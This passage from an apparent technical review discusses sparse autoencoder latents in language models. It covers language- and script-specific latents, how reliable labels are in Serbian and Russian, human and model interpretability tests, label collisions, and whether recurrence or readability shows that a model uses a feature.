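$$H = -\sum_k q_k \ln q_k$$

Entropy is zero if the latent fires in only one language, however strongly it fires, and highest if it fires equally often in all of them. A latent that fires on 40% of French tokens, 30% of Spanish tokens and none in other languages has an entropy of 0.68. However, a latent that fires on a single French word also has an entropy of zero, so Andrylie and colleagues added conditions. The latent must fire on more than 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of passages in one language, and less than half as often in every other language.

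In Llama 3.2 1B, only 540 of about two million latents met these conditions for one of 15 languages. The count includes just the latents that signal a language almost all the time, so it would exclude a latent for one Thai word, even though that latent is specific to Thai.

The 540 latents were mostly in the middle and late layers, while latents shared by at least nine languages were concentrated in the early and middle layers. This fits the view that a model first converts text into a representation that depends little on the language, processes that representation, and converts it back into a particular language at the end. The amount of sharing researchers find therefore depends on which layer they study. Brinkmann and colleagues studied a middle layer, and might have found less sharing near the output.

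The method can also make languages appear to differ. *ChronoLens* (2026) trains a crosscoder on five languages together and warns that it may produce latents that look specific to one language even if the languages don't systematically differ. For example, a penalty on summed strengths can shrink a shared latent more in one language than in another. The researchers therefore train a second crosscoder as a null comparison, and trust the division into shared and specific latents only if the first has at least twice as many specific latents as the second.

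Two studies also tested their latents by removing them. When Deng and colleagues removed the directions of a language's top two latents, the model's loss rose much more on that language than on others. In some layers, removing two French latents together raised the loss by more than the two separate removals combined. Andrylie and colleagues also found that suppressing a language's latents mostly harmed the model's performance on that language. Counting how often the latents fired identified a text's language about as well as fastText, a standard tool for the task.

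These latents respond to context as well as to individual words. Deng and colleagues had GPT-4o write short sentences ending in a noun, then replaced the noun with its translation in another language. At the end of a Spanish sentence, a French or Korean noun activated the Spanish latents more strongly than it did on its own, and the latents for its own language less strongly. The effect was larger for French nouns, perhaps because French is closer to Spanish.

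But latents don't capture everything that decides which language a model writes in. In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) copied Gemma 3 4B's activation at the last token of one translation prompt into another prompt. When they did this at about the middle of the network, with an activation from a prompt that asked for English, 76–97% of outputs were in English, even if the activation came from an unrelated text. Removing latents for the original language, adding latents for English, or doing both left the share of English outputs at 0–5%.

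The SAE reconstructed these activations well, so poor reconstruction doesn't obviously explain the failure. Yet the 50 highest-ranked latents at these layers accounted for only about half of the direction that switches the output to English, compared with 80% of the corresponding direction a few layers earlier. Qian and Scherrer caution that a different dictionary might succeed, but with this one, knowing the latents for each language is not enough to predict or control the output language.

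### The same language in Latin letters

Hindi written in Latin letters is still Hindi, so a latent for the language itself should still fire. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) tested this by automatically romanizing sentences in many languages with non-Latin scripts. The study used Andrylie and colleagues' method to select latents for each language, once in its usual script and once romanized, and compared the two sets.

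In Llama 3.2 1B, the overlap between scripts was typically below 0.3 by the measure Brinkmann and colleagues used. The sets for romanized text had almost nothing in common with those for English either, so the model was not just treating the text as English. Even removing accents and other marks from romanized Hindi led to a largely different set. Verma and colleagues call the sets "near-disjoint". That seems right for Hindi, but with an overlap of 0.3, two sets of 100 latents would still have 46 in common.

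The overlap between scripts may be low because romanized text is unfamiliar to small models and they process it poorly. Verma and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, which could translate romanized text reasonably well, and still found low overlap. Anthropic reports that larger models share more circuitry between languages, but script still has an effect at these sizes.

Shuffling the words in each sentence had much less effect on the overlap than changing the script. Languages with distinctive scripts, such as Thai and Japanese, often kept an overlap above 0.7 after shuffling, while several languages that use Latin letters kept somewhat less. This suggests that the latents respond mostly to which characters and words appear, not to sentence structure.

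These results cover only latents that Verma and colleagues selected for responding to one language, and script is one of the best clues to the language of a text. They didn't test whether a latent for plural nouns still fires on romanized Hindi. Their findings are therefore compatible with those of Brinkmann and colleagues, who studied 23 languages, including Arabic, Greek, Hindi and Korean. A model could have a single latent that fires on plurals in every script, as well as separate latents for "Hindi in Devanagari" and "Hindi in Latin letters".

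The selected units show signs of such a division. Those that survived romanization predicted a language's family, syntax and sounds better than those tied to one script. In tests on individual neurons, replacing the activity of neurons specific to Hindi's own script with their average on English made Llama 3.2 1B switch to fluent English. Doing the same to neurons active in both scripts changed its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by only about 5%. These tests didn't use SAE latents, which may behave differently.

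Automatic romanization may also differ from how people actually type. Serbian avoids this problem because people write it in both Cyrillic and Latin letters, and Karne used it to test whether labels carry over between scripts.

### What an SAE trained on English can find

Brinkmann and colleagues trained their SAEs on the Pile, which is mostly English. They checked how well the Llama SAE worked on web text in nine languages:

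| Language | Cross-entropy recovered |
|---|---|
| French | 0.929 |
| English | 0.926 |
| Indonesian | 0.921 |
| German | 0.903 |
| Dutch | 0.900 |
| Japanese | 0.876 |
| Finnish | 0.858 |
| Turkish | 0.852 |
| Chinese | 0.812 |

An SAE trained mainly on English can therefore preserve much of what the model needs to predict other languages. These scores are relative to a baseline that sets activations to zero, which makes them look high. Even so, the SAE fails to recover 19% of the loss in Chinese, compared with 7% in English.

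The English corpus may also inflate the measured overlap between languages. A feature that represents the plural in every language is often active in English text, so the SAE is likely to learn it. A feature for the Turkish plural alone would almost never be active, so the SAE would probably leave it out. A Turkish probe would then have to rely on latents that also work for English, and the overlap would be high whether or not the model also has a separate Turkish feature. Training a second SAE on equal amounts of text in all 23 languages and repeating the ablation test would show how much the English corpus affects the result.

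*Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) makes a similar comparison for steering. For both Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, the researchers trained one set of SAEs on English Wikipedia and another on Wikipedia in 21 languages, with the same architecture and settings. Each corpus has 2.1 billion tokens, but the reported 30,000 training steps cover only about 123 million of them, or roughly six million per language for the multilingual SAEs. With so little training, many latents may not have converged.

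To steer a model towards a language, the researchers take the average SAE code on that language, subtract the average code on all the other languages, and add the result while the model is writing. They prompted each model to translate into one language and steered it towards another. With Gemma, the multilingual SAEs beat the English ones on every reported measure of language accuracy and text quality, and they also did better on summaries. With Llama, the multilingual SAEs were mostly better too, but by a smaller margin.

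Since the settings were the same, the difference probably comes from the training text. But we can't tell from it whether the multilingual SAEs found more shared features, because each steering vector combines many latents and the researchers didn't match latents between the two dictionaries. The improvement could come from clearer latents for individual languages, better reconstruction of non-English text, or both.

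Their results for Llama Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, show what a dictionary can lose. They calculated the correlations between the steering vectors for different languages and how much of the pattern a single main direction explains. If $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_N$ are the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix, separability is

$$s = 1 - \frac{\max_j \lambda_j}{\sum_j \lambda_j}$$

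Separability is close to zero when all the vectors lie along nearly the same line, which makes languages hard to tell apart. It was lower in Llama Scope's codes than in the model's own activations at every layer, and steering with Llama Scope had almost no effect. The researchers suspect that English-heavy training text and the design of the SAEs both contributed.

Deng and colleagues did find some latents for particular languages in Llama Scope. A few clear latents could exist even if most of the average code varies in the same way for every language. Picking out those latents may be enough for work on one language, but a claim that the dictionary is faithful on all languages needs better evidence.

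### Models that each know one language

A multilingual model may share features across languages simply because those languages use the same weights and often the same tokens, such as numbers, names and punctuation. Models each trained on a different language share neither, so matching features between them would be better evidence that the languages themselves lead models to the same concepts.

The Goldfish models make such a test possible because each was trained on text in only one language, and all have the same design and a comparable training budget. They are small models covering 350 languages. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) uses them to test whether structure common to all languages can emerge without joint training. It also includes larger models from individual language communities, such as Minerva and Bielik, to see whether the findings hold at larger scale,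 although these models are less closely matched.

Zhou and Salhan (2025), in *Linguistic Universals*, propose a version of the test that uses SAEs, but report no results. They would train an SAE on every layer of each model and run translations of the same sentences through all the models. For each pair of languages, they would correlate the latents' activity across the sentences and match the latents one-to-one. The alignment score would be the average correlation of the matched pairs. They would then check whether this score is higher for languages that are related, have similar grammar or use the same script, which could help separate the effect of script from that of ancestry.

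One baseline shuffles the order of the second model's latents before matching, but the assignment doesn't depend on their order, so the score would stay the same. Another shuffles the sentences so that they are no longer paired with their translations, which does test what score to expect by chance. A third matches a model's latents to a shuffled copy of themselves, which should give a perfect score and only confirms that the method works. Matching two SAEs trained on the same model from different seeds would be more useful, since they often learn different latents.

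The definition of a universal feature has a similar problem. Zhou and Salhan propose to link all matched latents into clusters and call a cluster universal if it covers at least 50%, 75% or 90% of the languages. But one-to-one assignment gives every latent a partner in every other language, however weak the correlation. If a cluster includes every latent linked directly or indirectly, every cluster covers every language. Dropping links below a minimum correlation would fix this, and so might the alternative they mention, which looks for tightly connected groups.

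They expect to find universal latents for punctuation, numerals and brackets. Finding them would show that separately trained models can learn some of the same features, but it would be weak evidence that the models share features for grammar or meaning. Lan and colleagues excluded many matches of this kind from their comparison of English models. Matching latents for the plural or the past tense would be much stronger evidence, especially between languages with different scripts.

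## Can people read the features, in any language and any field?

People can often tell what a latent responds to, and large language models that take the same tests get similar results. But the tests are small, and none compares readers with different native languages or from different fields. Labels also seem to be less reliable outside English. In one study, latents failed to respond to a meaning up to four times as often when it was expressed in Serbian as when it was reworded in English.

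Suppose a latent has the label "diseases", and a reader fails to predict whether it will fire on a Serbian sentence about malaria. If the latent responds to hospitals instead, a better label would solve the problem. If the reader doesn't know Serbian, a translation would solve it. If the latent fires on diseases in English but only sometimes in Serbian, a label could do little more than warn readers that it is unreliable there.

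### The same meaning in English, Russian and Serbian

A fixed rule converts Serbian Cyrillic into Latin letters, so a researcher can change a sentence's script and nothing else. Karne used 300 English sentences from news, educational and travel texts and their professional translations into Russian and Serbian, with the Serbian in both scripts. Each of the four versions of a sentence also had a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence of similar length, for a total of 3,600 texts. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the paraphrases, and two native speakers of each language checked them, correcting 4% of the English paraphrases, 9% of the Russian and 29% of the Serbian.

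Karne used Gemma 3 27B and public SAEs with 16,384 latents at each layer. Karne recorded which latents were active at the last token of each text and compared the sets using the Jaccard index, which is the number of latents in both sets divided by the number in at least one. If an English sentence activates latents 3, 8, 15 and 20 and a Russian one activates 8, 15 and 42, they share two of five latents, so the index is 0.4.

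An English sentence and its Russian paraphrase share only their meaning. The sets of latents active on them had an average overlap of 0.39, compared with 0.13 for an English sentence and an unrelated Russian one. At one middle layer, about 22 latents were active per text. For sets of that size, an overlap of 0.39 means about 12 shared latents, and 0.13 means about five. The overlap was highest in the lower-middle layers, where it reached 0.57.

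More of the active latents stayed the same when only one property changed. The average overlap was 0.73 when only the script of a Serbian sentence changed, 0.63 for an English sentence and its paraphrase, and 0.50 for the same sentence in Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic. The script overlap is much higher than the overlap Verma and colleagues found after romanizing text, but they counted only latents selected for responding to one language, whereas Karne counted every active latent.

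### Latents that fail to fire in Serbian

Karne then asked whether latents with labels such as "Olympic athletes" fire on the same content in Serbian. The labels came from Neuronpedia, a public directory of latents, and Claude Sonnet had written them. Karne first found every case in which a latent fired on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase. A language model then removed latents whose labels described spelling, script or a particular language, leaving about two thirds of the labels. The result is a pool of pairs, each made up of a latent and a sentence. For any other version of the sentences, such as Serbian Cyrillic, the miss rate is

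$$\text{miss rate} = \frac{\text{pairs in which the latent does not fire on that version}}{\text{all pairs in the pool}}$$

Suppose the pool has five pairs, three for a "diseases" latent and two for an "airport" latent. If the "diseases" latent fires on two of its three sentences in Serbian Cyrillic and the "airport" latent fires on one of its two, two of the five pairs are misses, so the miss rate is 40%.

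Neuronpedia had labels for four layers:

| Layer (of 62) | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

The "up to four times" figure comes from layer 53, where the miss rate averages 30.1% across the two Serbian scripts, compared with 7.3% for reworded English. At layer 16, the ratio is 1.4. The gap widens with depth because latents become both more reliable in English and less reliable in Serbian. It was even wider in the much smaller Gemma 3 1B, where the deepest layer tested had a miss rate of 54% in Serbian and 6% in English.

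The absolute gaps between languages are upper bounds because Karne kept only pairs in which the latent fired on both the English and the Russian sentence. Suppose 100 sentences mention a disease, and a latent fires on 80 of them in each language, independently of the other languages. Suppose also that within a language, it always treats a sentence and its paraphrase alike. The latent then fires in both English and Russian on 80% of 80, or 64 sentences, and only these enter the pool. The miss rate for the English paraphrases is zero, because the latent fired on all 64 originals. In Serbian, it still fires on only 80% of the 64, so the miss rate is 20%, even though the latent is equally reliable in every language.

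This doesn't affect the comparison between the two Serbian scripts, since Karne used neither of them to select pairs. There was no clear difference at layer 16, but at layer 53 latents missed Cyrillic 1.35 times as often as Latin. A likely reason is that the model was trained on less Serbian Cyrillic. Serbian makes up only about 0.2–0.27% of web pages in a large public crawl, and by one estimate about 70% of Serbian text online is in Latin letters. Nobody outside Google can check this against Gemma's training text, and the scripts also differ in other ways. For example, the same text takes about 15% more tokens in Cyrillic than in Latin letters. Differences in token count were almost unrelated to the overlap between scripts, but Karne doesn't report whether they were related to the miss rates.

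Some misses may not be real failures. Karne looked only at the last token, so if a latent fires on the Serbian word for "disease" in the middle of a sentence and is inactive by the end, that counts as a miss. A different latent may also have fired, such as a more general one for health.

### Is the latent or the label at fault?

The miss rate measures how consistently latents fire, and labels only determine which latents are in the pool. The ratios between Cyrillic and Latin were similar without that filter. A more accurate label, such as "diseases, less reliably in Serbian", would therefore leave the miss rate unchanged, but it would stop readers from expecting too much. The latent might then meet the definition of universal interpretability for these languages, depending on the pass mark. But a reader who knows that a latent misses a third of Serbian sentences still can't tell which ones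 it misses.

To see how far the labels were at fault, Karne inspected 60 misses by hand. In 92% of cases, the label at least partly described the latent's strongest examples. But the labelled concept was at least partly present in only 58% of the sentences that the latent had missed. In the other 42%, the latent had fired on English and Russian sentences that didn't contain the concept. For example, one latent labelled "access to resources" fired in both languages on a sentence about flush toilets in ancient Harappa and Mohenjo-daro, which few readers would have predicted from the label in any language.

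Labels written from the strongest examples are often incomplete even for English text, which explains a substantial share of the apparent failures in Serbian. Karne made these judgments alone and could see which script each latent had missed, so the percentages are approximate. Karne suggests that drawing the examples from several languages before writing a label might help, but the study did not test this.

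### Finding the odd one out

A test can leave out the label and show readers only the passages. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, two researchers at EleutherAI took such a test themselves, using 56 latents, about 14 from each of four layers of SmolLM2 135M, a very small language model. Each question had five short passages. Four activated the latent and had the active tokens highlighted. The fifth, an "intruder", did not activate it and had random tokens highlighted. The researchers had to find the intruder, and guessing would be right 20% of the time.

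The researchers were right 65% of the time on average, and 78% when the passages were among those that activated the latent most strongly. They scored over 80% on a third of the latents and below 30% on one in seven. On a smaller set of 40 latents, the two researchers' scores had a correlation of 0.87. People can therefore recognise what many latents respond to without a label, although these two researchers know far more about SAEs than most people.

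Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores on the same test correlated at 0.84 with the human scores across the 56 latents. Tests that use a label correlated less well with them, at 0.69 for fuzzing and 0.50 for detection. This suggests that a poor detection score often comes from a problem with the label, not the latent. But detection, unlike fuzzing and the intruder test, doesn't highlight any tokens, which may explain part of the gap. Each human score is based on only 10 to 20 questions, so even a perfect automatic test would not correlate perfectly with the human scores.

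The same method can test whether a reader can tell a latent's strong activations from its weak ones. In this version, all five passages activate the latent, but one does so more or less strongly than the rest. In 51% of trials, Llama 3.1 70B found a weak passage among four of the strongest, but it did worse than chance at finding a strong passage among weak ones. A label such as "diseases" may therefore be accurate for a latent's strong activations but uninformative about its weak ones. People also found the intruder test hardest with weak activations.

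### Students, doctors and everyone else

Two other studies tested readers who had not helped to design the method. In *C2R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited three people at a university who had high-school-level English. The paper mainly aims to train SAEs that don't split one concept between several latents, and it used the readers to check its automatic scores. They worked on 30 latents sampled from ordinary and modified SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. For each latent, they looked at passages that activated it, described it in a sentence, and predicted which of 15 new passages would activate it.

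The three readers' predictions matched those of GPT-5-mini 97.3% of the time, though a person and a model can agree on a wrong answer. The correlation between their scores for whole latents was lower, from 0.63 to 0.86 depending on the reader. Still, GPT-5-mini scored about 0.92 on larger samples of latents from the same kinds of SAE, so the readers were probably right most of the time too. This is some evidence that describing typical latents doesn't require excellent English.

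But each reader wrote their own description, so this tests the weaker claim defined earlier, that every reader has *some* label that works for them. It doesn't show that a label written by one of them would have worked for the other two.

The readers in *Explanations that Transfer* did share labels. The study trained SAEs on a search system's embeddings, each of which represents a whole passage as one list of numbers, rather than on a language model's activations for single tokens. Five medical experts each saw a latent's description and a passage, and rated from 1 to 4 how likely the latent was to be active. There were 30 latents with one passage each, and half of the passages activated their latent. The average rating was right for 27 of the 30. In the other three cases, the passage activated the latent but the experts thought it would not.

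That is a good result, but the test was easy. The researchers drew the 30 latents at random from the 60 with the highest automatic scores, so we can infer little about a typical latent. Averaging five opinions also removes individual mistakes, so a single expert might do worse. With only 30 passages, a result of 90% is consistent with a true accuracy of about 74% to 97%.

None of these studies gave the same latents and labels to readers with different native languages, cultures or expertise, so they don't test universality across readers. The native speakers in Karne's study judged whether paraphrases were natural and kept their meaning, and never saw a latent or a label. The medical study had no readers without medical training, so we can't tell how much that training helped. One of its latents, labelled "kidney stones", was strongly active on a passage that begins with "urolithiasis". A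 doctor knows this means kidney stones, but other readers might not realise the label applies.

To test this directly, doctors and people without medical training could use the same labels to predict each latent's activity on the same passages, some medical and some not. If the two groups differed only on the medical passages, the problem would be the readers' knowledge. If both groups did badly on the same latents, the label or the latent would be the more likely cause. English speakers and Serbian speakers could take a similar test with translated labels, and a third group who know both languages would show whether translation had changed the labels' meaning.

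### Language models as stand-ins for readers

Nearly all label scores come from language models because paying people to check millions of latents would cost too much. The results above support using large models to score labels when an ordinary educated reader could answer the questions. Smaller models are less reliable. On the intruder test, Llama 3.1 8B was right only 27% of the time, barely better than guessing.

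Agreement between models is weaker evidence than agreement with people. In the intruder test, the scores of two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and QwQ 32B, correlated at 0.91 with each other, but at 0.84 and 0.78, respectively, with the human scores. The models may share some mistakes, although the human scores also rest on far fewer questions, which would lower their correlations anyway.

Models and people may also need different kinds of help to interpret features. The EleutherAI researchers could recognise many latents from examples alone, but in *Explanations that Transfer*, a medical language model with four billion parameters did better with written descriptions. On the medical corpus used to train the SAE, its predictions of feature activity correlated with the actual activity at 0.44 when it had a description and at 0.31 when it had raw examples. Descriptions also led different models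 to more similar predictions. They were less useful on five other medical collections, where the correlations fell to between 0.23 and 0.33.

A more basic problem is that large language models differ from human readers. A large model can process Serbian and medical terms such as "urolithiasis", so its success with a label doesn't show that people without this knowledge could use the label. A small model may also fail with a label that is clear to a specialist. A claim about all readers therefore needs scores from people as well as models.

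### One label for 101 latents

Readers may not be able to identify a latent from its label, even when the label is accurate. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, reanalysed 722 latents from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-70M that Marks and colleagues had labelled by hand, and found only 235 different labels. "Plural nouns" appeared on 101 latents across both models and many layers, and 82% of latents shared their label with at least one other.

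To measure how far a label narrows the choice, McCann uses entropy. If $n_a$ of the *N* latents have label *a*, the uncertainty that remains after reading the label is, on average,

$$\sum_a \frac{n_a}{N} \log_2 n_a \ \text{ bits}$$

Identifying one of four latents takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If two are labelled "plural nouns" and the others "dates" and "colours", a reader who knows the label still has to choose between two latents half of the time, which leaves 2/4 × log₂ 2 = 0.5 bits of uncertainty. Identifying one of the 722 latents takes 9.5 bits, and the labels provide 6.65 of them. The missing 2.85 bits are equivalent to choosing between about seven equally likely latents.

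The label "plural nouns" leaves out the differences between these latents. According to the annotators' notes, one was active in algebra, another in scientific text and another in several languages, while others predicted the words "are" or "were". Two latents labeled "plural nouns" in different models' dictionaries therefore may not match, since they could respond to different nouns or predict different words.

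Standard label tests can easily miss labels that are too broad to tell similar latents apart. They check whether a label predicts one latent's activity, usually against passages chosen at random, so "plural nouns" could do well for many latents at once. McCann proposes testing each latent against its closest neighbours instead. Suppose latent A fires on plural nouns in algebra and latent B on plural nouns in recipes. The reader gets A's label and two passages, one that activates only A and one that activates only B, and has to say which is more likely to activate A. The reader can only guess if the label is "plural nouns", but can choose easily if it is "plural nouns in algebra". This seems a sensible addition to the usual tests, though McCann has not yet tried it on real latents.

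McCann also suggests a simpler correction, dividing a label's score by the number of latents that share it, but this is too crude. A score of 0.95 for "plural nouns" would fall to 0.009 even if the label were perfectly accurate, and changing the wording slightly for each latent would restore the score without giving readers any new information.

Latents can also share a label for good reason. If several layers carry the same information forward, their latents should have the same label, and if models really learn the same features, so should matching latents in different models. The 82% may also be higher than in a random sample of latents, since the most common labels in this collection mostly concern singular and plural. McCann expects labels written by language models to be shared even more often, but the study contains no such labels.

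### New words for machine concepts

Longer labels can separate some of these latents, but others may have no short phrase that describes them well. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* counts a latent as interpretable if a person can intuitively tell which passages activate it, even if they can't put its meaning into words. A latent that people can recognize but not describe might pass the intruder test and still fail every test that relies on a label.

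Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose coining new words for such cases. They assume that people and machines have different concepts, which makes understanding a model partly a problem of communication. The new words would name either human concepts that we want to teach a model or a model's concepts that people need to learn. A good word should be general enough to use in many contexts but specific enough to be informative. The label "plural nouns" is too general to be informative, while a list of every word on which a latent fires would be too specific to use in many contexts.

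In their demonstrations, one new word controls the length of a model's responses and another makes its responses more varied. Both show that a new word can be useful for instructing a model. But people already have the concepts of length and variety, so the demonstrations don't show that people can learn a concept that only the model has.

A new word for a latent works only for people who have learned it, whereas an ordinary label works for anyone who knows the language and the subject. Huang and colleagues suggest writing labels in a programming language, which has the same drawback. But readers could learn a new word from examples in their own language, which might avoid some translation problems. To test this, researchers could teach people the word using one set of passages, then ask them to predict the latent's activity on passages from another language or field. If they did no better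 than people given an ordinary label, the new word would not be worth learning.

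## Does recurrence or readability show that a model uses a feature?

Recurrence and readability are both evidence that a model uses a feature, but neither is enough to show it. Separately trained models may share a feature because they process similar text, and we can use a label to predict when a latent fires without knowing what the latent does. The strength of the evidence depends on how often features that a model does not use also recur or get good labels.

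### The two arguments

The argument from recurrence has four premises:

1. Latents that fire on the same text appear in the dictionaries of several separately trained models.
2. The models arrived at these features independently.
3. The best explanation of independent agreement is that the features correspond to something real.
4. If a feature corresponds to something real, the models compute with it.

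The conclusion is that the models compute with these features. The argument from readability has three premises:

1. A reader can describe what a latent responds to.
2. The description predicts when the latent fires on new text.
3. A latent would be unlikely to follow a meaningful description so closely unless the model used the property described.

The conclusion is that the model uses that property.

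Many latents satisfy premise 1 of the first argument, and fewer satisfy premises 1 and 2 of the second. The doubtful premises are 2 and 4 of the first argument and 3 of the second. Latent Q in the earlier toy model is readable and could recur, but no later layer uses it.

The existing results are mixed. Within GPT-2, the latents that reappear across seeds carry most of the signal. But in SharedSAE, how well a label fits a latent in one model closely predicts how well it fits in another, while the latent's effects transfer much less reliably.

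### Shared text as a common cause

Premise 2 fails if the models learned from overlapping text, as most of those compared so far probably did. The SAEs add further common causes, since they usually share a training objective and often a corpus. Agreement would then be evidence about the text or the method, and premise 4 would not follow.

Bayes' rule shows how much this matters. Recurrence changes the odds that a model uses a feature by a single factor:

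$$\frac{P(\text{used} \mid \text{recurs})}{P(\text{unused} \mid \text{recurs})} = \frac{P(\text{used})}{P(\text{unused})} \times \frac{P(\text{recurs} \mid \text{used})}{P(\text{recurs} \mid \text{unused})}$$

Suppose that half of all features are used and that 90% of the used ones recur. If only 10% of unused features recur, recurrence multiplies the odds that a feature is used by 9, and a recurring feature has a 90% chance of being used. If shared text makes 60% of unused features recur, the factor falls to 1.5 and the chance to 60%. Adding more models may not help. If those unused features recur because of a pattern in the text, they will also recur in a tenth model trained on that text, and the factor will stay near 1.5.

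A model has limited capacity, and training rewards only what improves its predictions, so it seems unlikely that many models would compute an elaborate property and then not use it. This reply to the common-cause objection is strongest for features that take several layers to compute, such as whether a request is harmful. It is weaker for a latent that fires on the word "Tuesday", because the model receives each token's identity at the first layer, and the residual stream can carry it forward whether or not a later layer uses it. The objection is therefore most serious for simple features, which are also the easiest to match and label.

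### Readable latents in untrained networks

An untrained network has learned nothing, so readable latents found in one can't be evidence of learned computation. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used five versions of each model:

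- the ordinary trained model
- a model with random weights, drawn to have the same mean and variance as each of the trained weight matrices
- the same, but with the trained model's token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer) and its output matrix left in place
- the model as it was before training began
- a control, in which the trained model receives a new random vector every time a token occurs, so that "cat" never looks the same twice

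Llama 3.1 70B wrote labels for 100 latents from each SAE and was then scored on the fuzzing test. The score is the probability that a correctly highlighted example ranks above an incorrectly highlighted one, so guessing scores 0.5. In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained model and the randomized versions overlapped, while the control stayed near 0.5. Reconstruction quality showed a broadly similar pattern. Training the SAEs on a billion tokens instead of 100 million gave similar results in the cases tested.

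In Pythia-70M, labels for the randomized versions scored relatively low, but the gap between trained and randomized models narrowed as the models grew. This dependence on size may explain why Bricken and colleagues found that label scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one. Cross-entropy recovered doesn't help with this comparison, because an untrained model predicts text very badly with or without an SAE.

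It is less strange than it sounds that a random network has readable latents. Text is already sparse, since each position holds one token out of tens of thousands. If an input *x* is a sum of a few directions, *x* = *Dz* with *z* mostly zeros, then multiplying it by any weight matrix *W* gives

$$Wx = (WD)\,z$$

The directions change, but the sparse code *z* stays the same, so an SAE trained on the output could still find it. Real networks also contain nonlinear steps. In toy experiments, random networks seemed to make some inputs easier to encode sparsely. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

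They point out that similar scores do not mean similar features. To compare the features, they measured how widely each latent's activity is spread over different tokens in its strongest examples, using the entropy measure that Andrylie and colleagues applied to languages. A latent that fires only on "Tuesday" has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on four different tokens has an entropy of ln 4, or about 1.39. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer. In the randomized ones, it was usually lower and didn't rise in the same way, so their latents tended to stand for one or a few tokens at every depth. Entropy alone can't test for meaning, though, because it was also consistently high in the control, where the latents had no readable meaning.

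This result counts heavily against premise 3 of the argument from readability. If a latent for a single token gets a high score in a network that has learned nothing, the same score in a trained network is not evidence that the network uses the latent. The objection is weaker for latents that respond to many different wordings of one idea, since the random networks seem to have few of them. This test randomized the language model, while *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* randomized parts of the SAE, so an SAE could pass either test and fail the other.

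Heap and colleagues did not match latents between networks, so their study doesn't directly test recurrence. The limited evidence suggests that recurrence is a better filter than readability, because the randomized GPT-2 that Gerasimov and colleagues tested had readable latents but few stable ones.

### Do models that share representations reason alike?

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, tested a version of premise 4 on whole activations instead of SAE latents. They gave 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness to 14 models from eight families, and checked some results on two larger models with 70 and 72 billion parameters. They compared the activations at the last token of each problem using centered kernel alignment (CKA):

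$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

*X* and *Y* hold the two models' activations, with one row per problem and the averages subtracted. CKA in effect makes a table for each model of how similar each pair of problems is, then takes the cosine similarity of the two tables. CKA is 1 if both models arrange the problems in the same way, even if one arrangement is rotated relative to the other.

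Usama and Chang divided each model's layers at the point where a simple classifier could first predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. The average CKA between models was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. They conclude that models encode problems similarly but produce answers in different ways.

Similarity also predicted shared success poorly. CKA averaged 0.897 on problems that at most four of the 14 models solved, and 0.830 on those at least ten solved. Pairs of models that gave different answers were more alike (0.951) than pairs that gave the same answer (0.906). Mathematics was the exception, with lower CKA on hard problems (0.76) than on easy ones (0.89). The researchers' explanation is that there are few correct ways to do arithmetic, so models that succeed must work similarly, but they acknowledge that they thought of this only after seeing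 the result.

The paper also gives a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274 after the decision point. CKA can be inflated when there are few inputs relative to the number of dimensions, and the paper uses a couple of hundred problems for activations with thousands of dimensions. A low CKA does not prove that two models reason differently, since they could take the same steps and represent the results differently.

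Randomly initialized models had an average CKA of 0.864 with each other, compared with 0.612 for trained models in the same comparison. Similar architectures that process the same problems can therefore have similar representations without having learned anything, and training seems to have made these models less similar. This result supports the common-cause objection, although CKA is a much coarser measure than matching individual latents.

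Usama and Chang also trained a classifier to predict from one model's activations whether its answer was correct. The classifier could do the same for another model with 66% accuracy, but always guessing the more common outcome gives 62.9%, so the shared signal was weak. As a causal test, they then removed the directions that the classifier relied on, and only 1.5% of answers changed. That test used the five problems that all 14 models had solved, so at most 70 answers could change, and 1.5% is about one answer. On 224 problems that most models had solved, 5.5% changed.

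The shared information about correctness is reportedly present but not causally used. That may be true of this signal, but correctness is an unusual case. A student can solve an equation without relying on a sense of whether the answer will be right, and a model might do the same. Removing information about correctness therefore reveals little about whether models use shared features for the content of a problem, such as a quantity or a date.

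### Does readability predict steering?

*Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* tested whether SAEs with more readable latents are better for steering, as we might expect if readable latents were usually the ones a model uses. It compared 90 SAEs on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 3B. They covered five types of SAE and six levels of sparsity, from about 50 to 820 active latents per token. A language model wrote and tested labels for 1,000 latents in each SAE. The researchers then steered with 100 of these latents, and a language model rated each response on how well it expressed the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was.

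Kendall's rank correlation between the two scores was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.16 to 0.42. The correlation is 1 if the more readable SAE in every pair also steers better, −1 if it always steers worse, and 0 if the two outcomes are equally common. Ignoring ties, a value of 0.298 means the more readable SAE steered better in about 65% of pairs. The association is real but weak. It was strongest for the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54 with about 50 active latents. With 520 or more, it was slightly negative but not distinguishable from zero, as each group had only 15 SAEs.

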